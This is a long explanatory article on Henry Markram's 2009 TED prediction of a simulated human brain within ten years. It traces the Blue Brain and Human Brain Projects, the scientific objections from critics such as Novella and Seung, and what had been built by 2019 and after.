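# Henry Markram's 2009 TED talk and its claim of a simulated human brain within ten years

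## What Markram said in 2009, and what the claim committed him to

On 22 July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that he and his colleagues could build a brain within ten years. If they succeeded, he said, they would send a hologram to TED to talk to the audience. Markram led the Blue Brain Project, which he had founded in 2005 at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, to simulate brain tissue on a supercomputer. By the time of the talk, the project had modelled a cylinder of rat brain two millimetres long. The ten years ended in July 2019, and writers on brain simulation and artificial intelligence have since used the claim as a test case for bold forecasts.

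The date of the talk comes from two posts written at the conference. Popova (2009) reported in *TEDGlobal Highlights* that the event opened in Oxford on 21 July, and Brain Pickings (2009) showed Markram among the second day's speakers. TED released the recording that October under the title "A brain in a supercomputer". It runs for 14 minutes and 50 seconds, and the promise takes up roughly the last ten seconds.

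### Markram and Blue Brain before the talk

Markram, born in South Africa in 1962, made his name by recording from living brain cells. He trained under Bert Sakmann, who won a Nobel Prize for the patch clamp, a technique that measures the electrical activity of a single cell through a fine glass pipette. Markram advanced the technique by patching several connected cells at once, which let him follow the signals passing between them. *Out of the Blue* (Lehrer, 2008), a profile in the magazine Seed, describes this work.

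Those cells are neurons. A neuron receives signals on fine branches called dendrites. When the voltage across its membrane rises far enough, it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down an output fibre called the axon. An axon can form a synapse where it touches another cell's dendrite. A spike arriving at the synapse releases chemicals that raise or lower the receiving cell's voltage. The human brain has about 100 billion neurons and at least 100 trillion synapses, according to *In Search for Intelligence, a Silicon Brain Twitches* (Naik, 2009), a Wall Street Journal article published a week before the talk.

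Markram began with a much smaller unit, the neocortical column. The neocortex is the outer layer of a mammal's brain, and Markram treated it as one small circuit repeated many times. In a rat, the column is half a millimetre across and holds about 10,000 neurons. Markram (2006), in *The Blue Brain Project and the Emergence of Perceptions*, a lecture at an IBM research conference, put the human column at about 100,000 neurons and the number of columns in a human brain at about a million. Multiplying these figures gives the 100 billion neurons of the whole brain. A single column therefore looked like a large step, because once the team knew how to build one, it could adapt and copy it to build the rest. But the unit was less secure than this calculation suggests, and Markram admitted in the same lecture that one can "debate forever what a column is".

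A simplified-neuron simulation reduces each cell to a few equations, so one machine can simulate a great many cells. Blue Brain instead chose a biologically detailed simulation, which reproduces each neuron's shape and electrical behaviour. The software divides the neuron's branches into small compartments, 400 to a cell in Lehrer's account, and calculates what happens in each from moment to moment. A compartment's voltage depends on the current through its ion channels (proteins in the membrane that let charged atoms pass), the current from neighbouring compartments, and the signals arriving at its synapses.

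To assemble the column, the team recorded from about 10,000 real cells and sorted them by shape and firing pattern, which gave about 300 types. The software then produced digital copies of each type, with small variations, and packed 10,000 of them into a column-shaped space. Next it found every point where an axon touched a dendrite, about 100 million in all. An axon in living tissue touches nearly all its neighbours but passes signals to only about a tenth of them, so the model had to match that proportion. Markram explained in 2006 that where the team lacked a measurement, it assumed a value and looked for an experiment that could replace the guess. The column was therefore a statistical reconstruction of a typical circuit, not a copy of any particular rat's wiring.

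By March 2008 the column was running. Lehrer reported that it had about 30 million synapses. *Reverse-Engineering the Brain*, a set of project slides by Markram and Felix Schürmann, Blue Brain's project manager, had named that number as the target. Markram said 10 million at TED, and Naik's article gave the same figure. When the team fed in electrical pulses like those in a young rat's brain, clusters of neurons began to fire in step, although nobody had programmed them to. The researchers then compared the circuit's activity with recordings from rat tissue and adjusted the software where the two differed. Critics suspected that a model with so many adjustable numbers could produce any output its makers wanted. Schürmann replied to Lehrer that the experiments left the team little freedom. These results were evidence that the model resembled a slice of tissue, but not evidence about perception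 or behaviour, since the team had not yet connected the column to anything that could perceive or behave.

### The talk from beginning to end

Markram opened *A brain in a supercomputer* (2009) by stating his team's goal of building "a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain". He said that four years of work on a small part of the rodent brain had produced a proof of concept, and that the team was now scaling the project up to the human brain. He gave three reasons for the effort. First, people need to understand the brain to get along in society. Second, animal experiments cannot go on forever, so scientists should gather their findings into a working model, which he compared to a Noah's Ark for data. Third, two billion people suffer from mental disorders, and the existing drugs are largely the product of trial and error.

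Markram spent most of the next few minutes on a theory of perception, which he introduced as one among many. According to this theory, the brain builds its own version of the universe and projects it around us "like a bubble". He argued that the moon looks huge on the horizon because the bubble does not stretch 380,000 kilometres, so we compare the moon with the buildings inside the bubble and decide that it is big. Decisions like this, he said, sustain the bubble. When we open a door, we make thousands of them about the size of the room and the objects in it, and we infer 99 percent of what we see. He said that most anaesthetics work by adding noise, so that neurons can no longer understand one another and the patient cannot decide anything. He offered no experimental evidence for any of this, but he raised a narrower question that a simulation might answer, namely whether the brain has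 the machinery to build such a perception.

Markram compared the neocortex to a grand piano with a million keys, each key a column of neurons that produces one note, and suggested that disease in a column would put its note out of tune. His laboratory had spent 15 years taking the column's circuit apart and had made digital models of tens of thousands of neurons. He used a model of the circuit to explain how people can share a reality even though no two neurons are alike, in one brain or between brains. When the team swapped neurons, moved them or changed their number, the individual connections changed but the circuit's overall pattern did not. Markram concluded that members of a species share the same "fabric". If he was right, this also helped his plan to simulate a human brain, because the team could work from the common pattern instead of tracing one person's wiring synapse by synapse.

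Switching the circuit on takes mathematics and a large computer. Markram said the mathematics already existed. A handful of equations describe how neurons generate electricity and communicate, and the basic ones came from two Nobel laureates at Cambridge (Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, whom he did not name). The computing was the hard part. One neuron needs the power of one laptop, so a column needs 10,000 laptops, and IBM's Blue Gene supercomputer fit roughly that much power into the space of a refrigerator. Markram did not extend the calculation to 100 billion neurons. The ratio of one laptop per neuron was not fixed, either. In *The Man Who Builds Brains*, a *Discover* magazine interview, Kushner (2010) described a newer Blue Gene with more than 16,000 processors and about a thousand neurons assigned to each, though its trial runs had still covered only a single rat column.

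Markram then asked where in the column a rose would be if the column were shown a picture of one. To find it, the team ignored the individual neurons and synapses and mapped the raw electrical activity across the whole volume. They saw "ghost-like structures", electrical objects that he said held all the information about the stimulus. The next step would be to project these objects into "perceptual space" so that a person could step inside the reality the machine had created.

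This evidence was much weaker than it sounded. Markram conceded on stage that nobody had trained the column to create any specific reality, and he did not show that anyone could recover a rose, or any other picture, from the shapes. In 2006 he had presented an early version of the same exercise, in which random stimulation produced complex shapes once the neurons were connected. The column also came from a two-week-old rat's somatosensory cortex, which handles touch. Patterns in its voltage show that a connected circuit organises its activity, but not that it perceives anything.

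Markram closed by saying he hoped the audience was at least partly convinced "that it is not impossible to build a brain". He continued, "We can do it within 10 years, and if we do succeed ..."

### The wording of the promise

By the next day, Steven Novella's blog post *Artificial Brain in 10 Years?* (2009) had quoted Markram as saying that it was not impossible to build "a human brain". The transcript has only "a brain". It is fair to read the last line as a claim about the human brain, although a defender of the prediction might say that Markram never explicitly promised a human one. He had named the human brain as the mission in his first sentence and as the goal of the scaling-up a few seconds later, and he spoke of sending a hologram to hold a conversation, which a simulated mouse brain could not do.

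The deadline is also clear. Markram said "within 10 years" and repeated the interval for the hologram, which puts the date at July 2019. He attached no condition about money or computers. The "if" in the sentence applies to the hologram and concedes that the attempt might fail. "Can" is also slightly weaker than "will", because strictly Markram said only that building a brain was feasible in ten years, and someone able to build one might still not do it for lack of money.

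Markram did not explain how to tell whether he had succeeded. He did not say how much detail the model would contain, whether it would stop at cells or include molecules, or how closely its activity would have to match that of a living brain. For the rat column, the team could compare the model with slices of fresh tissue. Nobody can do that routinely with people, and Markram proposed no substitute. The hologram is harder to interpret. It may have been showmanship. The transcript marks laughter after an earlier joke about a surgeon but only applause here. Taken literally, the hologram is a demanding test and the only observable one in the talk.

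### What Markram said before and after

Markram had been far more cautious three years earlier. In May 2006 he told an audience at Boston University that Blue Brain would probably outlive everyone present and "may not be completed in our lifetime", according to Boston University's *Mind over matter*. He expected the rat column alone to take up to two more years. He agreed that researchers needed much more data about the brain, and argued that building a model would help them organise it.

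The column was then finished on schedule, and Markram shortened his timeline. "In ten years, this computer will be talking to us," he told Lehrer in the Seed profile, which makes it less likely that he improvised the talking hologram on stage. He expected a complete rat brain to take about two years, after which he planned to put the simulation into a robotic rat and see whether it bumped into walls. He now named hardware as the obstacle. By his estimate, an accurate simulation of the human brain would have to handle about 500 petabytes (500 million billion bytes) of data, and with 2008 chips the electricity would cost about $3 billion a year. He expected computers to keep improving exponentially and overcome this obstacle within ten years.

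In the Discover interview, published in February 2010, Markram said it would be technologically possible to build a model of the human brain within ten years and that "the only limitation is funding". He thought the computers might cost up to a billion dollars and the whole effort much more than the Human Genome Project. Missing data worried him less. He argued that once a model contains 5 or 10 percent of the biology, those facts constrain almost everything else, so the work speeds up as it goes. His forecast relied heavily on this argument, and ten years would have been a much more plausible estimate if it had held for the whole brain. But his evidence came from one small circuit that his own laboratory had studied for 15 years.

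| Date | Whole rat brain | Human brain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2006 | No date given; the column comes first | Perhaps not "in our lifetime" | Boston University |
| March 2008 | About two years away | Ten years or less | Lehrer |
| July 2009, before the talk | No date given | The team hopes for ten years | Naik |
| 22 July 2009 | No date given | Within ten years | Markram |
| February 2010 | Three years away | Possible within ten years, given funding | Kushner |

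The table shows that the target date for simulating a whole rat brain slipped by about three years, from about 2010 in March 2008 to about 2013 two years later, while the human brain stayed ten years off. Kushner put the rat's brain at 200 million neurons, or 20,000 times as many as the one circuit Blue Brain had simulated, and the human brain is 500 times larger than the rat's.

Markram was less sure about consciousness than the end of the talk suggests. He told Naik that if consciousness emerged in the model, the team would be able to say how, and that if it did not, they would know it took more than 100 billion interacting neurons. He told Lehrer that failing to create a conscious computer might be even more interesting than succeeding. These remarks separate building the brain from what it would then do, so a model without consciousness could count as both an engineering success and a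 discovery about the mind.

### Three ways to read the claim

On the most lenient reading, the simulation would only need as many neurons as a human brain, about 100 billion, however simple each one was. Anyone could check this by counting the neurons, but it isn't what Markram meant by building a brain. He dismissed most existing computer models as not concerned enough with the biology, and a simulation of 100 billion simplified neurons would be a larger model of the same kind.

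Markram's words best fit a biologically detailed model of the whole human brain. He used the adjectives "detailed" and "realistic" in his opening sentence, and he described extending the rat column, with its branching neurons and ion channels, to human scale. Such a model would also need all the regions outside the neocortex and the connections between them, but it would not need to reproduce any individual's brain. At TED, Markram did not promise whole brain emulation, the more ambitious aim of modeling one particular brain accurately enough that the model behaves as that brain would. Nor did he promise to map a person's connectome, the full map of which neurons connect to which, which emulation would probably require.

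The claim can also be read as promising a brain that perceives and speaks. The hologram is the test for this reading, and Markram's remark to Lehrer about a talking computer is a reason to take it seriously. To pass, the simulation itself would have to produce the hologram's side of the conversation. A detailed model could meet every anatomical requirement and still fail, because a human brain learns to talk over years, with a body and other people around it, and Markram didn't say at TED how the simulated brain would learn.

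## How the claim was received, and the scientific objections to it

The BBC covered the talk on the day Markram gave it, under the headline "Artificial brain '10 years away'". An early version of the story said Markram had "built" elements of a rat brain, and the BBC later changed the verb to "simulated". The story also carried the altered closing sentence about "a human brain". The blog post *Brain simulation* (2009) copied that sentence in August. Scientific American was still quoting it in 2010, in the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* and the journalist John Horgan's reply, *Artificial brains are imminent...not!* Many of the people who argued about the claim therefore knew it in the BBC's wording.

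Some of the coverage passed on Markram's enthusiasm. New Atlas, a technology news site, repeated his comparison of the neocortex to a rainforest and said the project's next stage would focus on the neocortical column, although Blue Brain had already simulated one. Jonah Lehrer, who had profiled Markram for Seed, wrote in Wired that nobody should take "ten years" as a literal estimate, because Markram had given the same figure two years before. That explains why the date kept moving, but it is less convincing as a defence, because Markram had also told TED when to expect the hologram, which suggests he meant the date literally.

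### The arithmetic of computing power

Steven Novella, a neurologist who blogs about science, hoped Markram was right but thought ten years was "pushing it". In *Artificial Brain in 10 Years?* he took Markram's figure of one laptop's worth of computing per neuron and worked out how much computers would have to improve. Going from the 10,000 neurons of the rat column to the 100 billion of a human brain is an increase of ten million times, or about 23 doublings. Novella assumed Moore's law, the rule of thumb that processors double in power every 18 months, so this would take about 35 years (he wrote 36). Ten years allow fewer than seven doublings, a gain of about a hundredfold. On these assumptions, a computer of the same class in 2019 could simulate about a million neurons, one hundred-thousandth of a human brain.

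Novella's calculation also assumed that the simulated column ran as fast as living tissue. According to project slides by Markram and Schürmann, each simulated second took 10 to 100 seconds to compute, even with a processor for every neuron. To keep up with a conversation, a hologram that answers questions would need a further tenfold to hundredfold gain in speed, which would take another five to ten years at Novella's rate.

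The calculation was too pessimistic in other ways. A richer project can buy a bigger machine, and better software can get more out of each processor. Supercomputers had also been improving faster than single chips because their builders used better chips and put more of them into each machine (Feldman, *TOP500 Meanderings*, 2017). According to Koomey's *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time*, the most powerful supercomputers doubled in performance every year from 2002 to 2009, but only every 2.3 years in the following decade. The table applies both rates to Novella's question.

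| Performance doubles every | Gain in ten years | Time to grow ten million times | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | About 100 times | 35 years | Novella |
| 12 months | About 1,000 times | 23 years | Koomey, 2002–2009 |
| 2.3 years | About 20 times | 53 years | Koomey, 2009–2019 |

The machines scatter widely around the later trend, so the last row is only a rough guide. But other figures also show a slowdown. The speed of the world's 500th-fastest supercomputer grew by 90 percent a year from 1994 to 2008 and by about 55 percent a year over the next few years, according to eWeek's *China's Tianhe-2 Still World's Fastest Supercomputer*. Feldman named electricity as a major constraint, because a computing centre that has reached the limit of its power supply cannot just add more processors.

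In its slides, Markram's team proposed to load many neurons onto each processor and accept a slower simulation rather than wait for a ten-million-fold gain. A human brain would then need an exaflop machine, one that performs a billion billion operations a second, with about 100 petabytes of memory. The fastest computers of 2009 had just passed a thousandth of that speed. If performance had kept doubling every year, an exaflop machine would have arrived in 2019, the date Markram gave. His hardware forecast was therefore a reasonable extrapolation, but the trend was about to end. In June 2011 he told a supercomputing conference in Hamburg that a cellular simulation might be possible by 2023, again on roughly an exaflop machine, according to insideHPC's *Digital Brain by 2023?* (2011). The American supercomputer Frontier passed an exaflop in 2022.

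But an exaflop machine would not have produced the hologram. The slides allowed half a day of computing for each second of brain activity, so a one-minute answer would take a month. If the simulated brain had to learn to speak first, one year of its childhood would take about 43,000 years. For simulations of a developing brain, Markram and Schürmann listed a computer 100,000 times faster, which could simulate a year in a day. Novella thought hardware would be the biggest obstacle, but running a detailed model slowly became feasible only a few years late. The more serious objections concerned what to put into the model.

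### Unknown wiring, and the worm

Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist who studies connectomes, objected that Blue Brain lacked the data to connect its model neurons correctly, and that a faster computer could not supply it. He wrote this in his book *Connectome* (2012), in a passage that Scientific American printed as *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. Seung gave Markram credit for the realism of the model neurons. But nobody had a connectome of the cortex, so Blue Brain followed Peters' Rule, which treats connectivity as random and assumes that each contact between an axon and a dendrite becomes a synapse with a certain probability. Researchers had already found violations of the rule, and Seung expected them to find many more. He argued that errors in the wiring would make the simulation wrong.

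Markram had told the TED audience that neurons "choose very carefully who they connect with". A statistical rule can capture some of this selectivity, for example by giving each pair of cell types its own probability of connecting, but it can't recover connections that depend on an individual animal's experience. Those connections matter little in a model of a typical circuit, but a simulated brain that is supposed to talk would need them because it must have learned a language. Seung added that a simulated brain needs rules for how it changes. Markram's model already adjusted the strength of its synapses, but real brains also create and remove synapses and grow new branches, and scientists' models of those processes were much cruder.

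Seung acknowledged that Blue Brain, which had models of cells but no connectome, could add one later. He used *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons, to examine whether that would be enough. Scientists had known the worm's connectome since the 1980s but had simulated only small parts of its nervous system. Most of its neurons do not fire spikes, so the standard simple models don't fit them, and they are harder to record from than mouse neurons. The wiring diagram also didn't show whether each synapse excites or inhibits the receiving cell. A simulation needs both the wiring and good models of the cells, and researchers still lacked those models for the worm.

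Seung also gave another reason why the worm is an awkward comparison. Its 302 neurons fall into about a hundred types, so nearly every neuron needs its own model. The cortex has far fewer types than neurons, and a good model of one type can serve for a huge number of cells. The difficulty of simulating a brain therefore doesn't simply rise in proportion to its size. Still, the worm was a serious problem for a ten-year forecast, because it had the smallest nervous system anyone had fully mapped, and more than two decades later no one had produced a working simulation of it. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found that models based on the worm's connectome and connected to a simulated body could by then reproduce specific behaviours, which is real progress but far short of simulating the whole animal.

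Researchers also didn't know how much detail a simulation needs. "[Markram] thinks it's the neuron," the neuroscientist Jim Olds said in IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), then asked what would follow if the important unit were smaller, such as an ion channel. Seung pointed out that the chemicals neurons release can drift away from a synapse and affect distant cells, which a wiring diagram doesn't show. Zanichelli and colleagues still listed the necessary level of detail as unresolved sixteen years after the talk.

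### What a simulation would explain

Markram's reply to the complaint about missing data was that the gaps are a reason to start building. In *The Blue Brain Project*, an opinion article, Markram (2006) argued that computers had become powerful enough to begin assembling what scientists knew into biologically accurate models. He took encouragement from Wilfred Rall, who worked out how a neuron's branches shape the signals passing through it, by Markram's account despite "fierce resistance from the entire community", which saw no need for such complexity. Building the column had also shown Markram's team which measurements were missing. This is a good argument for building models, but it gives no reason to expect a finished one by a particular year, and the more gaps the model exposes, the longer the work should take.

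Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist who was writing a book about models of the brain, thought the plan was circular. Markram presented the simulation as a way for scientists to test ideas about the brain without experimenting on animals. Lindsay agreed that this would be very valuable, but thought scientists would already need very advanced ideas about the brain to build such a simulation, so building it could not be a step toward those ideas. "Once neuroscience is 'finished,' we should be able to do it," she told Ed Yong, who interviewed several critics for The Atlantic on the tenth anniversary of the talk. She also doubted that a brain in a computer would explain any more than a brain in a skull does (Yong, 2019, *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise*).

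The most careful reply was *The scientific case for brain simulations* (Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues, 2019), written by ten scientists in the Human Brain Project, the European Union programme that Markram had initially led. One of them was Felix Schürmann of Blue Brain. The paper distinguishes a model (a set of equations with all the numbers filled in) from a simulator (the software that runs it), and compares the simulator to calculus. Newton had a hypothesis about gravity, but he needed calculus to work out what orbits it predicted, and if the predictions had failed he could have used the same calculus to test another hypothesis. Similarly, neuroscientists can treat each model of a brain circuit as a guess, run it, compare the result with recordings and revise the guess.

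This answers Lindsay's objection for small circuits, because a wrong model can still be useful if an experiment shows where it is wrong, but it doesn't support the ten-year claim. Einevoll and colleagues described the first large models as "nothing more than plausible skeleton models", and said that nobody in the project expected to understand the brain just by collecting data and putting them into a large simulator. They called brain network simulation "still in its infancy". Markram, by contrast, had presented the rat column at TED as a proof of concept, ready to be scaled up.

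Anne Churchland's team at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory simulates networks of neurons to study how brains combine sights and sounds. She told Yong that she could do this with hundreds of thousands of neurons and that it was unclear what 70 billion would add. Other researchers had also learned a good deal from small or simple models. Xiao-Jing Wang of New York University showed how neurons wired in a certain way can stay active after a stimulus has gone, which is the basis of working memory. Chris Eliasmith's model Spaun, at the University of Waterloo, does simple arithmetic with 2.5 million simplified neurons. Each of these models started from a question about what the brain does. The critics Yong quoted objected that the big simulation did not start from one, and that the money could have paid for many projects that did.

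Einevoll and colleagues argued for large-scale brain simulation by comparing the brain with the weather. Forecasters use known physics and chemistry to connect events tens of metres across with the circulation of the whole planet. Neuroscientists understand single neurons fairly well and can observe whole animals, but they do not understand how networks of neurons produce behaviour. Einevoll's group thought that only simulation was likely to connect the two levels, and judged weather models and whole-brain simulations to be similar in computational complexity.

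Adrienne Fairhall, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington with a background in physics, rejected the comparison. She told Yong that a brain, unlike a planetary system, "is built to be about other things". It takes in information about the world and moves a body that changes the world. A simulation of the tissue alone could get all the physics right and still miss what the tissue is for. Her objection applies only to simulating a brain without a body, so in principle a team could meet it by attaching eyes and limbs. Markram had planned to put his rat simulation into a robot, but the talk did not mention a body, and adding one makes the ten-year task larger.

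Another weakness of the comparison is that a forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, whereas brain modellers, as Einevoll and colleagues admitted, had no agreed target to check their simulations against. They might try to match the exact timing of each neuron's spikes, each neuron's average firing rate, or only the average across a population. The right choice depends partly on how the brain encodes information, which nobody knows.

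In 2019 Markram told Yong that he had never meant the simulation to do much of anything and had not set out to build an artificial intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with his remarks to IEEE Spectrum in 2009. "That's the secret about Blue Brain," he said, describing a machine that would search the internet by itself to become more real, "like a Pinocchio".

### The cat-brain dispute and the missing test

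In November 2009, four months after his TED talk, Markram attacked a claim by Dharmendra Modha, a computer scientist at IBM's Almaden laboratory. Modha had announced a simulation with nearly as many neurons and synapses as a cat's cortex. It ran on 147,000 processors with 144 terabytes of memory and won the Gordon Bell prize for high-performance computing. IBM had been Markram's partner since 2005, but by Seung's account the relationship soured when Modha started a competing project.

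Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer, Bernard Meyerson, and sent copies to reporters. He called the announcement a "scam" and a "mass deception of the public", and said that the simulation was not even as complex as an ant's brain. Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM's Cat Brain Simulation as "Shameful and Unethical" Hoax* (2009) described him as "incandescent with fury". His scientific objection was that Modha had used point neurons, which have no branches or detailed ion channels. He wrote that anyone with a big enough computer could connect a billion such points, and that his own team had run tens of millions of them as a benchmark before it bought its Blue Gene.

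Modha replied that he had never claimed to have built a cat's brain. IEEE Spectrum reported that he corrected every journalist who interviewed him, saying that it was "a cat-*scale* simulation". As a simulation of that scale, the work was an achievement in computing. The software spread an enormous calculation almost evenly across the machine, which is difficult and which any larger brain simulation would also have to do.

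Sejnowski placed the two projects at opposite extremes. Modha simulated simplified neurons at great scale, and Markram simulated a tiny piece of tissue in biological detail. Simplified neurons may leave out something essential, while the details of real ones are almost endless and mostly unknown. Both simulations ran far slower than real time. Neither had senses or muscles, and their activity looked more like sleep or epilepsy than a cat's behavior. Modha had also predicted that in 2019 a supercomputer would be able to simulate the basic elements of a human brain in real time. Sejnowski, who was more hopeful than most about building brains, thought the result would at best resemble "a baby brain, or perhaps a psychotic one".

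Markram's neurons were more realistic than Modha's, as Seung acknowledged, but Seung thought the letter had damaged Markram's own project. If anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and call the result a brain, Blue Brain needed to show why its own equations were different. "How do we know that Markram isn't a scammer too?" he asked. Horgan made the same point more rudely, comparing both simulations to the plastic brains that neuroscientists keep on their desks. Realistic neurons are not sufficient proof of a realistic brain, because the model's wiring can still be wrong. They may not always be necessary either. Einevoll and colleagues, including Schürmann, wrote that more biological detail does not by itself make a model more realistic, and that point neurons reproduce the recorded spikes of real cells extremely well.

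Seung considered the lack of a clear test of success a "potentially fatal flaw" in Markram's research. A conversation with the simulation might serve as a test at the end, but researchers couldn't use it to measure progress before then. The field has since developed its first standard benchmarks, which score models on how well they predict neural activity. But Zanichelli and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the field still lacked standardised criteria for judging an emulation. They wanted tests that also cover behaviour in a body and responses to controlled interference with the brain.

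Behaviour can be misleading when it is the only test. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked much like a fly, although worms have no legs and the researchers learned nothing about either animal from the model. Zanichelli and colleagues give a similar example for language, in which a model trained on a person's diary could imitate that person's style without reproducing anything of their brain. A talking hologram at TED in 2019 would therefore have needed other evidence, such as a match between activity inside the simulation and recordings from living brains.

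## What had been built by 2019, and what has been built since

In January 2013, the European Union chose Markram's Human Brain Project as one of two research "flagships", each due to receive about €1 billion over ten years. The other was a programme on graphene. The European Commission had created the competition to help European industry catch up with the United States in computing. A jury of 25 experts, whose names the Commission kept secret, picked the winners from six finalists, according to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong—and How to Fix It* (2015). At least one juror was a neuroscientist, and the rest came from other fields. Christoph Ebell, later the project's executive director, said Markram told the officials "exactly what they wanted to hear".

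Markram now said the project would be able to reconstruct and simulate the human brain, cell by cell, within a decade, which moved his deadline from 2019 to 2023.

### The Human Brain Project changes course

The project received €607 million rather than a billion, with €406 million coming from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023). The billion-euro figure included roughly $570 million expected from national research ministries and other institutions, few of which had committed any money by 2015. The consortium had 112 member institutions, many of which worked on things other than simulation.

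In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the Human Brain Project's executive committee cut a large part of its research on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour. Eighteen laboratories left. That July, more than 150 scientists signed an open letter of protest to the European Commission, and the number soon grew to about 800. *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* quotes them as calling it "not a well conceived or implemented project".

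A mediation committee of 27 scientists then heard both sides, and all but two agreed with the critics on almost every point. Their 53-page report of 2015 described serious conflicts of interest. Markram and two other scientists controlled the board that distributed the money, and some of the money went to their own projects. Markram also sat on all the advisory boards while reporting to them. The mediators said the project had raised "unrealistic expectations" about understanding the brain and treating its diseases. But even severe critics supported the project's plans for software and shared data.

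In February 2015, the Human Brain Project's board voted to replace the executive committee with a larger body, and Markram lost his place in the leadership. The project brought cognitive neuroscience back and put more of its effort into research infrastructure. That work produced EBRAINS, an online platform with brain maps, data and simulation software that other scientists can use.

By the time its funding ended in September 2023, the Human Brain Project had mapped about 200 brain regions in three dimensions and built personalised computer models of epilepsy patients' brains. A trial with 356 participants was testing whether these models could guide surgeons. The project had not simulated a whole human brain. "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain," said Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who was a member of the project. Timothy O'Leary of the University of Cambridge doubted that the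 project would have won its funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal".

### The rat circuit of 2015

Blue Brain published its main scientific result of the ten years in October 2015. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) described a biologically detailed simulation of about 31,000 neurons in 0.29 cubic millimetres of cortex from a two-week-old rat. The tissue came from the area that handles touch on the hind limb. This area has no visible columns, so the team defined the unit as the smallest cylinder in which the density of dendrites at the centre was close to its maximum. The cylinder was slightly narrower than the 2009 column but held three times as many neurons, partly because the team had recounted the cells and found that earlier studies had underestimated their density.

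The team had recorded from more than 14,000 neurons, but only 1,009 had stained well enough to become three-dimensional digital models. The software repaired branches that the slicing had cut off and made varied copies of each cell. It sorted the cells into 55 types by shape and 207 by shape and electrical behaviour together, then placed them in the six layers of the cortex.

To wire the circuit, the software found about 600 million possible contacts. It then removed most of them in several steps, until the number of synapses per connection and their spacing along the axon matched measurements from tissue. About 37 million synapses remained. This method was more careful than the single random rule Seung had criticised, but it still produced a statistical estimate of the wiring.

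In the most convincing test, the team varied the calcium level in the simulation. Calcium makes synapses more likely to release their chemicals, and the fluid around neurons in a dish usually contains more of it than the fluid in a living brain. The simulated neurons fired together in slow bursts at the higher level but irregularly at the lower one. The team then changed the calcium around real slices of rat cortex and recorded the same shift.

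Markram and colleagues also compared the circuit with experiments on living animals, without adjusting the model to fit each one. When they simulated the flick of a whisker, the inhibitory cells (which quiet their neighbours) tended to respond first, as they do in rats. The model also reproduced a pattern in which three neurons fire in a precise order, and a division between neurons that fire in step with the surrounding population and neurons that do not. These matches are good evidence that the method captured something real about cortical tissue, but they are somewhat selective. The team ran all of these comparisons near the point where bursts give way to irregular firing, and the three-neuron patterns vanished when the calcium level fell further. Too few of the model's cells reduced their firing after the whisker moved, and the model did not reproduce the slow alternation between active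 and quiet states seen in living cortex.

The circuit also left out blood vessels, glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), the chemicals that adjust whole networks, and plasticity, the changes in synapses that allow a brain to learn. It had no body and covered one brain region in young male rats. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 2.8 million for every one in the model. The circuit was about 0.015 percent of a rat's brain, based on Kushner's figure of 200 million neurons. Yong put the share at 0.15 percent, which would imply a rat brain with a tenth as many neurons.

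### How Markram explained the missed deadline

On the tenth anniversary of the talk, Markram told Yong by email that "political resistance (non-scientific)" had slowed the project considerably but would not stop it. He gave a fuller account the next year in *The Markram Interviews Part Three*, when Mackenzie asked him whether he had failed.

Markram answered that his team had not yet completed a digital brain but had passed most of the key milestones. He listed ten:

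- In 2007 the team could automatically reproduce the electrical behaviour of any neuron it had recorded.
- It then developed an algorithm for wiring a small circuit, built the circuit of 2015, and studied the activity that emerged in it.
- It learned to grow the shapes of neurons mathematically, because no laboratory could trace enough real ones for a whole brain.
- It extended its methods to a region of about 2 million neurons, and worked out how to connect the 11 million neurons of the mouse neocortex with 88 billion synapses.
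- It tested the approach on two structures outside the neocortex, the thalamus and the hippocampus.
- In 2018 it released an atlas of the cells in the whole mouse brain.

The eleventh milestone, a first draft of the whole mouse brain, was due between 2024 and 2028. The human brain was "not yet on the Blue Brain's roadmap". Modeling it would require a new phase of the project, more data than anyone had, and a computer 1,000 times more powerful than the one Markram's team was using, which was not the largest in existence. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's, so the estimate of computing power mostly reflects the difference in size.

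His best explanation for the delay was a shortage of data. He had expected neuroscientists to put their measurements into shared databases with common standards, but this had happened much more slowly than he hoped. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, supports him on the importance of data, naming the lack of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. But in 2010 Markram had told *Discover* that funding was the only limitation and that a small part of the biology would constrain almost all the rest, so he had known about the risk of a data shortage and discounted it.

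Political resistance explains less, because the delays began before it. By 2010 Markram's target for the rat brain had slipped by three years, and the open letter came only in July 2014, halfway through the ten years. By then Blue Brain had still not published a comprehensive peer-reviewed account of its column. The dispute probably slowed the work after that. Markram could make a better argument about money. He had told Discover that the effort would cost much more than the Human Genome Project, which Scientific American's 2015 article put at roughly $3 billion, and he never received anything close to that. But he did not mention this condition at TED, and more money would not have removed the scientific obstacles quickly. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* suggests a coalition with more than $10 billion for the human brain, and only in a decade or more.

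Markram also told Mackenzie that the media had turned his goals into something quite different, and that he should have done more to counter the hype. The BBC altered his closing sentence, but the ten-year timeline and the hologram were Markram's own words. Ebell said the hype also grew inside the funding process. Someone at a meeting would ask for a more exciting proposal, the scientists would promise more, and soon everyone was repeating the promise.

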